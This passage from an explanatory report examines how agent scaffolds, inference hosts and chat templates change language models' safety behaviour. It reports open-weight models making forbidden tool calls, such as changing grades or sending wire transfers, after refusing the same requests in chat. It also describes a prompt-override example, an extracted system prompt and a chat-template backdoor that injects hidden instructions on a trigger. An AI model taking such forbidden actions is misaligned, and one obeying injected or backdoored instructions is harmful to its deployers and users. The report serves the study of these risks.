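The first three are multiple choice, so a program could read off the chosen letter. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the replies to the fourth. Only 125 of the 2,617 questions, about 5%, test whether a model refuses a harmful request, so "safe" means something much broader here than in the earlier sections.

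Six models each answered 2,617 questions in each of four setups, for a total of 62,808 answers. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered sycophancy questions instead of Gemini 3 Pro, which left 60,112.

Gringras also preregistered the hypotheses and main analysis, filing them publicly before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Under the plan, a scaffold counted as equivalent to the direct setup only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference fell within 2 percentage points of zero. The paper lists the details that changed later, including the statistical model and the addition of Mistral.

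### Results for the three scaffolds

In the direct setup, 75.9% of answers were safe. Map-reduce lowered this to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. ReAct and multi-agent each lowered it by only 0.8 points. These two drops were statistically significant, but the upper ends of their 90% intervals, 1.2 and 1.4 points, were within the margin.

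That equivalence holds only for the average of the four benchmarks. The table shows the change from the direct setup in percentage points, using questions answered in both setups.

| Benchmark | Safe when asked directly | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
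| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

Only four of these twelve comparisons meet the equivalence test. The multi-agent scaffold seems harmless overall because its gain on TruthfulQA offsets much of its loss on BBQ. The BBQ loss came from passages that contain the answer, where accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. On passages without an answer, accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. A critic told to look for bias apparently pushes models to answer that nobody can tell, even when the passage gives the answer.

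Map-reduce's gain on XSTest and OR-Bench also needs careful interpretation, because three quarters of those requests are harmless and a scaffold that makes a model more willing to answer everything will usually raise the score. GPT-5.2 did improve under map-reduce, with needless refusals falling from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, which means it answered about 14 more of the 125 unsafe requests.

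### How the answer options disappear

Gringras used TruthfulQA as a control, expecting scaffolds to make no difference on it. When scores dropped by 19 points, Gringras looked more closely at what map-reduce does to a multiple-choice question.

Take an invented question in the style of BBQ. The passage says that Robert, who is 78, and Margaret, who is 24, were waiting at a pharmacy. The question is who had forgotten their prescription, and the options are (A) Robert, (B) not answerable and (C) Margaret. The passage gives no clue, so the safe answer is B. Map-reduce could handle it like this:

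1. The first call reads the whole question and writes two sub-questions, such as "What do we know about the two people?" and "Which of them forgot the prescription?"
2. A worker receives only the second sub-question. It doesn't see that "not answerable" is an option, and it may not see the passage either. It guesses Robert.
3. The last call receives the original question with all three options, along with the workers' answers. One of those answers now points to A.

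Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to see how often this happened. Markers for answer options appeared in 75 of the prompts for the first call but in only 8 of the 423 prompts for workers. Some questions had no options to begin with. DeepSeek's rate of biased choices on BBQ questions without an answer rose from 2.7% to 28.9% under map-reduce.

Gringras then tried a version that gives every worker the answer options and tells it to consider them. Five models answered 200 questions, half from BBQ and half from TruthfulQA. The share of the loss that this version recovered is

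$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{options restored} - \text{map-reduce}}{\text{direct} - \text{map-reduce}}$$

| Model | Direct (safe out of 200) | Map-reduce | Options restored | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

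Across the five models combined, restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss. The figures for individual models are rough, and GPT-5.2's could be anywhere from 4% to 67%. The new version also changed the workers' instructions, which may explain part of the recovery.

A separate check suggests that longer reasoning did not cause the drop. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step without splitting the question, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. Map-reduce lowered the same models' scores by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

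### Multiple choice and open questions

The missing options raise the broader problem that a safety score depends on the form of the question. Gringras gave five models 220 questions, each with and without answer options, and collected 4,400 answers. MMLU, a general knowledge test, served as a comparison.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
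| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety benchmarks, the switch moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, which is as large as many of the scaffold effects. But a program scored the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open ones, so a lenient judge could account for some of the gap. The lower MMLU score is evidence against a judge that is lenient on everything, but the judge could still have been lenient on particular benchmarks, since each had its own grading instructions.

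Open questions raised safety scores in the format test, but taking the options away from the workers in map-reduce lowered them. These results are compatible because the setups differ. In the format test, every call included the complete question, and the judge graded the open answer itself. In map-reduce, workers answer fragments of a question, and the final choice of letter is graded.

So part of the 7.3-point drop comes from a change in what the benchmarks measure. In the direct setup, BBQ and TruthfulQA measure whether a model can recognize the right answer in a list, but under map-reduce they also measure whether the scaffold passes that list on. Few chatbot users ask multiple-choice questions, so some of the loss would not occur in an ordinary product. But a company that uses map-reduce to sort documents into fixed categories could see the same loss. Other details, such as a warning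 in the middle of a long request, might also fail to reach the workers.

In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a post about the paper's first version, Gringras made the stronger claim that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding" and reported a 16.2-point gap for BBQ. The October 2026 version of the paper puts the gap at 4.8 points and says the experiments cannot show how much of the map-reduce loss comes from format and how much from reasoning. The newer position fits the evidence better, especially since restoring the options did nothing for Llama 4.

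The wording of a scaffold's own prompts also affects scores. Gringras ran all six models through a chain of four calls and changed only the instructions. Neutral instructions moved BBQ scores by less than 4 points. Telling the model to review its answer aggressively for bias lowered every model's BBQ score, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. An equally aggressive check for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score, by up to 18.7 points. Llama 4 gained about 10 points on TruthfulQA even with the mildest instructions, so the extra calls sometimes changed scores by themselves.

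### A small average and large differences

The average effect of a scaffold poorly predicts its effect on any particular model. This table shows how map-reduce affects each model's overall score and sycophancy score, where a higher percentage means less sycophancy.

| Model | Overall change (points) | Sycophancy, direct | Sycophancy, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
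| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | (excluded) | (excluded) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |

On the same sycophancy questions, Opus fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8, so the average barely moved. One possible reason for the difference is that the models split the questions differently. Opus included the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama 4 did so about a quarter of the time. Both models agreed with the user much more often when they included these details. However, Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and the questions where the models included these details may have been more likely to produce sycophantic answers anyway.

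The paper also estimates how much of the variation in all the answers each factor explains. Scaffold type explains 0.5% and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. It would be easy to read the first number as proof that scaffolds don't matter, but a yes-or-no outcome makes almost any such share small. A rough calculation from the four average scores gives

$$\frac{\text{variance between the four setups' averages}}{\text{variance of all the answers}} \approx \frac{0.0009}{0.19} \approx 0.5\%$$

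A 7-point drop in one of the four setups is enough to produce that result. The calculation also lets opposite effects cancel. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score, for instance, varied by 47.5 points depending on the scaffold. The benchmark's share is larger mostly because the sycophancy test is much harder than BBQ.

Gringras then asked whether averaging the benchmarks gives a dependable ranking of the models. The measure is a generalizability coefficient:

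$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{model}}$ is the variance from lasting differences between models, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the variance from changes in their relative positions when the scaffold or benchmark changes. The ranking should hold up with other scaffolds and benchmarks if the value is near 1, but probably not if it is near 0.

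The estimate is 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be anything from useless to very good. The calculation used only five models and four benchmarks, and leaving out the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58. Gringras reasonably concludes that nobody should base a deployment decision on a single combined score from these tests. But the study is too small to show whether such a score is reliable.

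### Limits of the study

Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models being tested. Many small choices about prompts and how to read answers could have suited Opus's style, and the paper rates the remaining risk as medium. When Opus is excluded from the results, the map-reduce drop shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear, while the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. Settling the question would require repeating the study with software built using another model.

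How the answer-reading program works also affects the size of the drop. The main analysis counts an answer as unsafe if the program can't find a valid letter in it, which happened with 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers under map-reduce. Excluding those answers cuts Opus's loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. In a side test of commercial agent software, an answer-reading program read the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which created a false gap of tens of points between two products. Gringras caught the error by reading the raw answers.

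The scaffolds were simple versions of common designs, with no web search, memory or outside data. ReAct's tools could do very little, and the model used one in only about a quarter of the runs. The sycophancy questions came from an earlier Claude model, which could make Opus's results look better or worse. The study doesn't cover dangerous capabilities or deception.

### Larger effects in agents with real tools

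Studies of more realistic agents have found much bigger changes in refusals. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, with and without five published scaffolds for scientific work. The researchers tried each request three times and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced a harmful answer. The table shows how many percentage points each scaffold added to the attack success rate for requests sent without a jailbreak.

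| Scaffold | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Without a scaffold, GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to one of the 50 requests, but inside DrugAgent it gave harmful answers to 36. GPT-6-Luna hardly changed on these plain requests, but the success rate against it of PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting a request, rose from 2% to between 8% and 30%, depending on the scaffold. With only 50 requests, a change of 2 or 4 percentage points is one or two answers and could easily be chance.

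Gringras also tested GPT-5.2, and the multi-agent scaffold lowered its overall score by only 3.9 points. The most obvious reason the results differ is that all of Lee and colleagues' requests were ones the model should refuse, so better truthfulness or fewer needless refusals could not offset a loss of refusals in the score. Lee and colleagues also counted the worst of three attempts, which gives higher rates than grading a single answer. The science scaffolds add instructions, specialist tools and many steps, any of which might make a harmful request look like routine work, but Lee and colleagues don't know which of these is responsible. Some of the increase could also come from better chemistry rather than weaker refusals, since an answer has to be useful to count as harmful.

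A second difference is that agents can cause harm through actions as well as words. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote matching requests for ordinary chat and for a model with tools that could, for example, change a student's grade or send a wire transfer. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, they measured how often it made a forbidden tool call when it had the tools. The rate was 10% for Command R 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B and 52% for Qwen3 14B.

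The scaffold was close to minimal, with a list of tools but no planning or memory. The versions with tools also named the tool to use, and this change in wording may explain part of the gap. Some refusals might have changed on a second identical run, as they do between random seeds, so the 10% figure is weaker evidence than the 52%. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt lowered Llama's rate from 37% to 11% and Qwen's from 63% to 39%.

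In both studies, the user openly asked for something harmful, so these failures differ from hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent receives. Gringras's four benchmarks would mostly miss these failures, because none involves a tool that can change anything outside the conversation. The 2-point equivalence result is therefore not evidence that an agent with real tools will refuse as reliably as the model does in chat.

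## gpt-oss and Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

An agent's tool calls also depend on who hosts the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs far more, so many deployers rent access from a host. Several hosts may sell the same model under the same name, but each chooses its own inference engine, which applies the template, passes on the settings and extracts the tool calls from the reply. Comparisons between hosts have found large differences in how well the same model does mathematics and uses tools, and engineers have traced some of these differences to specific faults in the packaging.

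### The harmony format

OpenAI's harmony format gives every message one of five roles, ranked from highest to lowest: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. The developer message holds what most people call a system prompt, along with the functions that an application offers. The system message holds settings such as the reasoning level, the model's knowledge cutoff date and the built-in tools. Text returned by a tool, such as a web page, has the lowest rank.

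The ranking of roles lets a host and its customers each set rules. A host can let customers attach a developer message to every prompt, but OpenAI warns in the model card that customers could use these messages to get around the model's guardrails if the host handles them badly. OpenAI therefore trained the model on examples of conflicts between roles to follow the higher-ranked role, so a host's rule in the system message should override a customer's rule in the developer message.

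This works only moderately well even in the correct format. OpenAI tested whether users could extract a password or a secret prompt, or get the model to write a forbidden phrase. Both gpt-oss models generally did worse than o4-mini, a model OpenAI hosts itself, although they resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. OpenAI concludes that developers may be less able to stop jailbreaks by putting instructions in the system message.

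Harmony also sorts the model's output into three channels. The "analysis" channel is for reasoning, and "final" is for the answer. "Commentary" is mostly for tool calls, but the model can also use it for a preamble, a short note telling the user what it is about to do. The programmer Armin Ronacher points out that reasoning is just text that the model writes before its answer. The software around the model has to find the channel labels and hide the reasoning from the user.

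That separation matters for safety because OpenAI deliberately put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's reasoning, which can therefore contain made-up claims and language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI made this choice because its earlier research had found that a model punished for "bad thoughts" can learn to hide them and still misbehave. In the model card, OpenAI tells developers to filter, moderate or summarize the reasoning before showing it to users. OpenAI's guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* adds that the reasoning may reveal the developer's private instructions.

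Under the same guide, hosts should return the reasoning in a separate field by default. Keeping it from users then depends on the host putting it in that field and the deployer not displaying it. OpenAI handles this in its own products, but a business that rents gpt-oss has to do it itself or check that somebody else has.

### When a host mixes up roles or channels

Suppose an airline tells its support assistant never to reveal another passenger's booking. If the host's software copies this rule into the user's message, a passenger who writes "ignore the rule above" has the same authority as the airline. Similarly, if the assistant reads a web page and the software labels it as a user message, an instruction hidden in the page would have the same authority as the passenger and outrank other tool output. The model might still behave well in either case.

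Instructions can also disappear. One proposed change to vLLM was meant to merge the system or developer instructions into the text that lists the tools. A code review found that, with one setting on, the change would have dropped those instructions, which could have included a deployer's safety rules.

Users have reported several channel errors on live services:

- The bug report *GPT-OSS-120B*, on the community forum of the host Groq, describes reasoning or gibberish at the start of replies in 4 of 10 requests, even though the user had set reasoning to "hidden".
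- A post on NVIDIA's developer forum describes a control token showing up in the visible text while the reasoning field was missing.
- In the Hugging Face discussion *assistantfinal, analysis keyword is contained in the huggingface gpt-oss-120 output*, users found channel labels and reasoning run together with the answer.

These are individual complaints, so they don't show how common the errors are. The third error probably occurs because software often deletes control tokens when it turns a reply back into text, but leaves harmony's role and channel names, which are ordinary words.

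A leak like this could expose harmful details that the model discussed in its reasoning before declining the request in its final answer. A test that graded only the final channel would count the reply as safe.

The opposite error hides text that users should see. vLLM treated preambles as private reasoning, as thepushkarp (2026) explains in *Fix Harmony preamble visibility in Responses API*. vLLM merged the fix, which changed six code paths, on February 25, 2026, more than six months after gpt-oss came out. If an agent announces that it is about to delete files and the message is hidden, the user could lose the chance to object.

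A host may also add its own instructions. On Databricks' community forum, a user named satusky reported that the system prompt for the gpt-oss models was ten times as long as for other models on the service. The user then got gpt-oss-20b, which was failing to call tools about a quarter of the time, to recite its prompt. The recited text included "You have no access to tools". A Databricks employee replied, after asking internally, that they would not treat a leaked snippet as a product issue related to tool use. That is reasonable, since a model can invent or garble its prompt when asked to recite it. The prompt's extra length is better evidence that the host had added something, but it doesn't show what effect the added text had.

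### Where the published template and the guide disagreed

A host could also follow the published files exactly and still use the wrong format. In August 2025, users compared the template in OpenAI's Hugging Face repository with OpenAI's written guide to harmony and found several differences, mostly in tool calling. Staff from Hugging Face and OpenAI joined the discussion.

| Reported problem | Reply | Status in the discussion |
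|---|---|---|
| Template treats a preamble as reasoning | Users showed that OpenAI's harmony software and the model both support preambles | No repair announced |
| Template keeps old reasoning before tool calls | Hugging Face proposed a change to remove it | Repair proposed |
| Template leaves out a marker that the model writes before JSON tool arguments | OpenAI said developers must add it by hand, because not all tool calls use it | Default left undecided |
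| Settings file does not list the end-of-tool-call token as a stop signal | None | Left open |
| Earlier replies end with a different marker from the one in the guide | OpenAI said that the template was right and the guide was wrong | Correction to the guide submitted |

Hugging Face explained that it had generally followed the output of OpenAI's harmony software instead of the written specification, because much of the format was still changing during development. That was probably the better choice, and it gave the right result in the last row. But it meant that the guide, the software and the template did not fully agree on the format.

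The user who reported the missing stop signal said the model kept writing after its tool call and went "off the rails". In an agent, if the engine doesn't stop the model there, the model could make up a tool result and carry on as if it were real.

Another complaint, *remove "commentary" from the valid channel list*, was that the system message listed commentary as an allowed channel even when the application offered no tools. None of these reports measured whether the mismatch affected refusals.

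On August 11, 2025, six days after the release, OpenAI published *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for hosts and others running the models. OpenAI acknowledges at the start of the guide that getting the models "to perform as expected might take some time", as quoted on its *gpt-oss* page. OpenAI's repository also contains a compatibility test for features such as tool-calling templates, and benchmarks to run against the finished service.

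One of the benchmarks runs each of the 30 questions from the 2025 AIME mathematics contest eight times. Willison reports in *Running a gpt-oss eval suite against LM Studio on a Mac* that this took about 3.5 hours on a laptop with gpt-oss-20b at the low reasoning level.

### The same mathematics contest on eleven hosts

In August 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b through the AIME 32 times on each of several hosts, requesting high reasoning each time. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduced the median scores on August 15 and again on August 20, after some hosts had made repairs.

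| Host | First results | Results on August 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | (not shown) |
| Google Vertex | (not tested) | 83.3% |

The test has 30 questions, so a score of 93.3% means 28 right answers and 80% means 24. The median of 32 runs is fairly stable, so a gap of four questions is unlikely to be luck, but Amazon's change from 83.3% to 80% is a difference of only one question.

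Lucas Pickup of Microsoft said Azure scored low because the service had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning level, so every request ran at medium. OpenAI's model card lists a score of 80.0% for gpt-oss-120b on this contest at medium without tools, which closely fits Pickup's explanation. After Microsoft updated the servers, Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

The customer had asked for one setting and received another without being told. The same error could affect safety, because OpenAI trained gpt-oss's refusals with deliberative alignment, a method in which the model reasons about written safety rules before it answers. A model that reasons less might apply those rules differently, but the Artificial Analysis scores don't measure whether it does.

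CompactifAI's 36.7% probably has a different cause, because the company sells heavily compressed versions of open models and so had changed the weights. Amazon had given no explanation when Willison wrote.

After fixing bugs in its own service, the host Fireworks AI argued that OpenAI had under-reported gpt-oss's tool-calling scores by 5% to 10%, because OpenAI had tested the model before those fixes or in a different setup. Fireworks averaged eight runs and published commands for repeating them. But it had a commercial reason to advertise high scores, and a difference in test setup would be enough to explain the gap. Still, a developer's published scores depend on its packaging as much as a host's do.

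Some of the variation lasted. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services offering gpt-oss-120b and found a spread of 9.5 points on the same contest and 4.8 points on a broader quality score. The contest spread is somewhat smaller than the one among the main hosts in August 2025, but the two tests used different methods and hosts.

### Why Moonshot AI tests its hosts

Kimi K2 is designed for agents, so a host that mishandles tool calls undermines its main use. After the release, users told Moonshot AI that tool calls were unreliable on some hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that customers tend to choose hosts by speed and price and can easily miss differences in accuracy. The company built the verifier so that customers could compare accuracy too.

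The verifier sends 4,000 requests to each host. Some should lead the model to call a tool, and others should get an ordinary reply. It compares each outcome with the official Moonshot service's outcome on the same request, and calculates

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of requests on which both services call a tool, $FP$ the number on which only the host does, and $FN$ the number on which only the official service does. A score of 100% would mean that they always agreed about when to call a tool.

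Even Moonshot's own service doesn't score 100% when compared with itself, because the engine samples tokens at random. When Moonshot repeated the test on its official service with K2-0905, the September 2025 version of K2, the average score was 84% and the lowest was 82.71%. Moonshot therefore treats any score above 80% as acceptable.

A second measure, schema accuracy, is the share of a host's tool calls that have the required format, with the right fields and types of data. These are some of the K2-0905 results from November 15, 2025:

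| Service | Agreement with official service ($F_1$) | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | (baseline) | 1,274 | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 80% or more | 1,453 | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 80% or more | 1,365 | 1,365 | 100% |
| Chutes | 80% or more | 1,271 | 1,229 | 96.70% |
| Baseten | 80% or more | 1,243 | 901 | 72.49% |
| Together AI | 80% or more | 1,266 | 911 | 71.96% |
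| Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 544 | 84.47% |

A server can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Every tool call from Groq's copy had the right format, but the copy too often differed from the official service on when to call a tool. Together AI's copy called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were invalid. Nebius's copy agreed least with the official service on when to call tools. The formula implies that both called a tool on only about 485 of the same requests, so Nebius's copy missed roughly 62% of the official service's calls.

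A host's results for one model are a poor guide to its results for another. On the same day, Moonshot tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before answering. DeepInfra's schema accuracy was 86.91%, compared with 100% for the other version, while Together AI's was 84.63%, compared with 71.96%. Chutes made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 for the official service, and its $F_1$ of 68.10% was below the 73% that Moonshot considered acceptable for this model.

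Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own service as the standard, so it is not a neutral judge. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), it also advertises that the official service does better at tool calls. But Moonshot published the test program and half of the requests, so a host that disputes a score can run much of the test itself. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* adapts the test for a separate testing package and makes the same kind of comparison.

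The measures also leave a lot out. $F_1$ counts a match if both services call a tool, even if they call different tools. A well-formed request to transfer money to the wrong account would still count as correct under schema accuracy.

### Three faults between Kimi K2 and vLLM

vLLM's blog post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how such differences arise. An engineer ran the verifier's requests on K2-0905 with vLLM 0.11.0. The model made 248 tool calls, 218 of them valid, while the official service made 1,286 valid calls in the comparison run. The engineer traced the problem to three faults, each in a different part of the software.

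Kimi K2's tokenizer has its own function for applying the chat template, which accepted the option to add a generation prompt only through a catch-all for options it did not name. For security, vLLM passes only the options that a function names explicitly, so it silently dropped this one. The rendered text then ended right after the user's message, and the model often just continued the conversation in plain text.

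To find the fault, the engineer rendered the text separately and sent it to vLLM's text-completion interface, which applies no template. Most of the failures disappeared, so the problem had to be in how vLLM applied the template. Moonshot then changed the tokenizer's configuration on Hugging Face to name the option. The engineer also proposed a change to vLLM that would let standard template options through.

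**Kimi K2's chat template could not handle message content in list form.** Earlier messages in which the assistant called a tool often had no other text. vLLM converted this empty text into its internal format, a list with one empty item. K2's template was written for plain text, so it inserted the list's programming notation into the conversation. Moonshot fixed the template so that it checks which kind of content it receives.

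**vLLM's parser discarded tool calls with incorrectly formatted labels.** K2 is supposed to label each call with the tool's name and a number, as in "functions.search:2". Sometimes it wrote "search:2" instead, particularly when earlier calls in the conversation had labels from another system. The parser, which extracts tool calls from the reply, discarded any call whose label had no full stop.

Moonshot's official service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model sees them. This step does not come with the weights, and Moonshot advised other hosts to add it. The engineer proposed a more tolerant parser and found that the first two repairs had already made the odd labels much rarer.

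The post gives scores only before and after the whole set of repairs, so it is impossible to say how much each one contributed.

| Service | Tool calls | Valid calls | Schema accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM before the repairs | 248 | 218 | 87.9% |
| vLLM after the repairs | 1,325 | 1,007 | 76.0% |
| Official service | 1,286 | 1,286 | 100% |

(The post's text gives 971 valid calls after the repairs, but its table gives 1,007, as does Moonshot's list of November 15.)

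Valid calls rose more than fourfold, and the repaired version's $F_1$ of 83.57% was about as high as the official service's agreement with itself. Schema accuracy fell, though. Before the repairs, the model rarely called a tool, and most of its few calls were valid. Someone who looked only at schema accuracy would have concluded that the repairs made things worse.

About a quarter of the repaired version's calls were still invalid. In some, the model called a tool that had appeared earlier in the conversation but was not available in the current request. Moonshot's official service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which stops the model from generating tokens for any tool not on the current list. vLLM had no equivalent, though the two teams were working on one. Baseten, Together AI and three other services had schema accuracies of 72% to 73% in November, close to vLLM's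 76%, so they may also have lacked such a component.

Calls to unavailable tools are a safety problem as well as an accuracy problem. If a deployer lets an agent send email for one task and removes that tool for the next, the model may still try to send an email. A scaffold that checks each call against the current tool list will reject the attempt, but one that runs any call it recognizes might send the email.

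The first fault could also have affected K2's refusals, because the generation prompt is among the template tokens that Leong and colleagues found very important for refusing requests. The engineer measured only tool calls, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

### The 2026 version

Moonshot released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6 in 2026. Users had kept reporting odd benchmark scores after K2 Thinking came out, and the company found that wrong sampling settings caused a significant portion of them. In response, it fixed the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for thinking mode on its own service, and began checking that applications send the model's earlier reasoning back when they should.

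These rules did not explain everything. Moonshot compared its official service with several others and found that differences in scores were widespread. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the six checks it now uses:

- a preliminary test of whether the service enforces the required settings, which a host must pass before the rest
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images
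- MMMU Pro, which tests whether the service prepares images correctly
- AIME 2025, whose long answers can expose memory errors and damage from compression that short tests miss
- the earlier tool-call test, with both of its measures
- SWE-Bench, a programming test in which the model works as an agent

Moonshot has published everything except the SWE-Bench part, which needs a separate protected environment to run the code. For comparison, it lists the official service's scores of 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on the image part of MMMU Pro and 98.4 on the AIME, averaged over 32 runs.

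The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. A host can practically run it before launching a model, but it is too slow to repeat after every small software change. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models, works with the developers of vLLM and other engines on fixes, and plans to keep a public list of results. These steps should help, since the three vLLM faults affected anyone who ran the same combination of files.

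The fixed settings protect users only where the host enforces them. Anyone who runs the weights can choose another temperature, and high temperatures can weaken refusals. Moonshot says the rule is for accuracy and has not published a comparison of refusals with and without it.

### No comparison of refusals across hosts

The OpenAI and Moonshot tests measure accuracy and tool use, not refusals. A host could pass all of them while answering more harmful requests than the developer's own service. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares hosts on measures such as price, speed and context length. But no published study appears to have sent the same harmful requests to several ordinary hosts of the same open weights and compared the refusals.

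*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that the choice of inference engine often changed a model's benchmark accuracy by several percentage points, with the largest effects in reasoning models. This is indirect evidence that a model's refusals may also vary between hosts, since hosts use different engines. Hosts also differ in their templates, added prompts and compression.

Average scores can hide part of the effect. The same study calculated a disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which an engine gives a different answer from a reference engine:

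$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left(y_i \neq y_i^{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs, and each term is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. In many cases $D$ was consistently larger than the difference in accuracy. For example, if two engines each answered 5 of 100 harmful requests, with no request answered by both, their attack success rates would be identical but $D$ would be 10%.

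*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared official model services, including on safety, with "shadow APIs", which resell access to models without documenting where the requests go. It found evidence that some resellers sold one model under another's name, so a researcher who measures safety through such a service may be testing the wrong model. These results provide little evidence about ordinary hosts, and a difference in behavior alone doesn't establish its cause.

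The same caution applies to audits of ordinary hosts. *DiFR* (2025) compared the output of several companies serving Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and found that some diverged much more than others. A host can diverge because it has compressed the weights heavily, or simply because it uses a different tokenizer or chat template. (Statistical tests for a substituted model have become cheap, and the authors of one, *Forty Questions* (2026), checked 104 services for $7.20.)

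Even the operators of a well-run project may not know exactly what they are testing. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from different models. Its operators tried to avoid heavily compressed models, but some hosts may have served lower-precision versions without saying so. At first, the site also ran open-weight models without system prompts, while the private models usually had their developers' default instructions. Differences in refusals on such a site could come from the missing prompts, the compression or the models themselves.

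Moonshot's method could measure refusals with little change. A tester would send harmful and harmless requests to the official service and to each host, and count how often the two both refused or both complied. The tester would first have to compare the official service with itself, as Moonshot did for tool calls, to measure how much disagreement comes from random sampling. With 400 harmful requests per host and refusal rates near 95%, a difference of less than about three percentage points could easily be chance.

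## Chat templates altered to carry hidden instructions

The faults in the Kimi K2 and gpt-oss templates were accidents, but someone could also change a template on purpose and republish the model. The altered copy would answer most requests as the original does, but when a message contained a chosen trigger, the template would add an instruction that neither the user nor the deployer had written. Hidden behavior of this kind is called a backdoor.

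Earlier backdoor attacks usually altered the model's weights, for example by poisoning the training data, or required control of the victim's servers. In July 2025 Pillar Security, a company that sells tools for detecting such tampering, showed that editing the chat template is enough. Its post, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025), demonstrated the attack on one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Pillar and researchers at Fujitsu then ran much larger tests, which Fogel and colleagues published in 2026.

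In the earlier notation, with $h$ for the hidden instruction, the altered template $T'$ works like this:

$$T'(s, m) = \begin{cases} T(s + h,\ m) & \text{if } m \text{ contains the trigger} \\ T(s, m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weights $\theta$ stay the same. Without the trigger, the original and altered templates produce identical text, so a benchmark that never includes the trigger can't distinguish the altered copy from a clean one.

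### What the attacker needs

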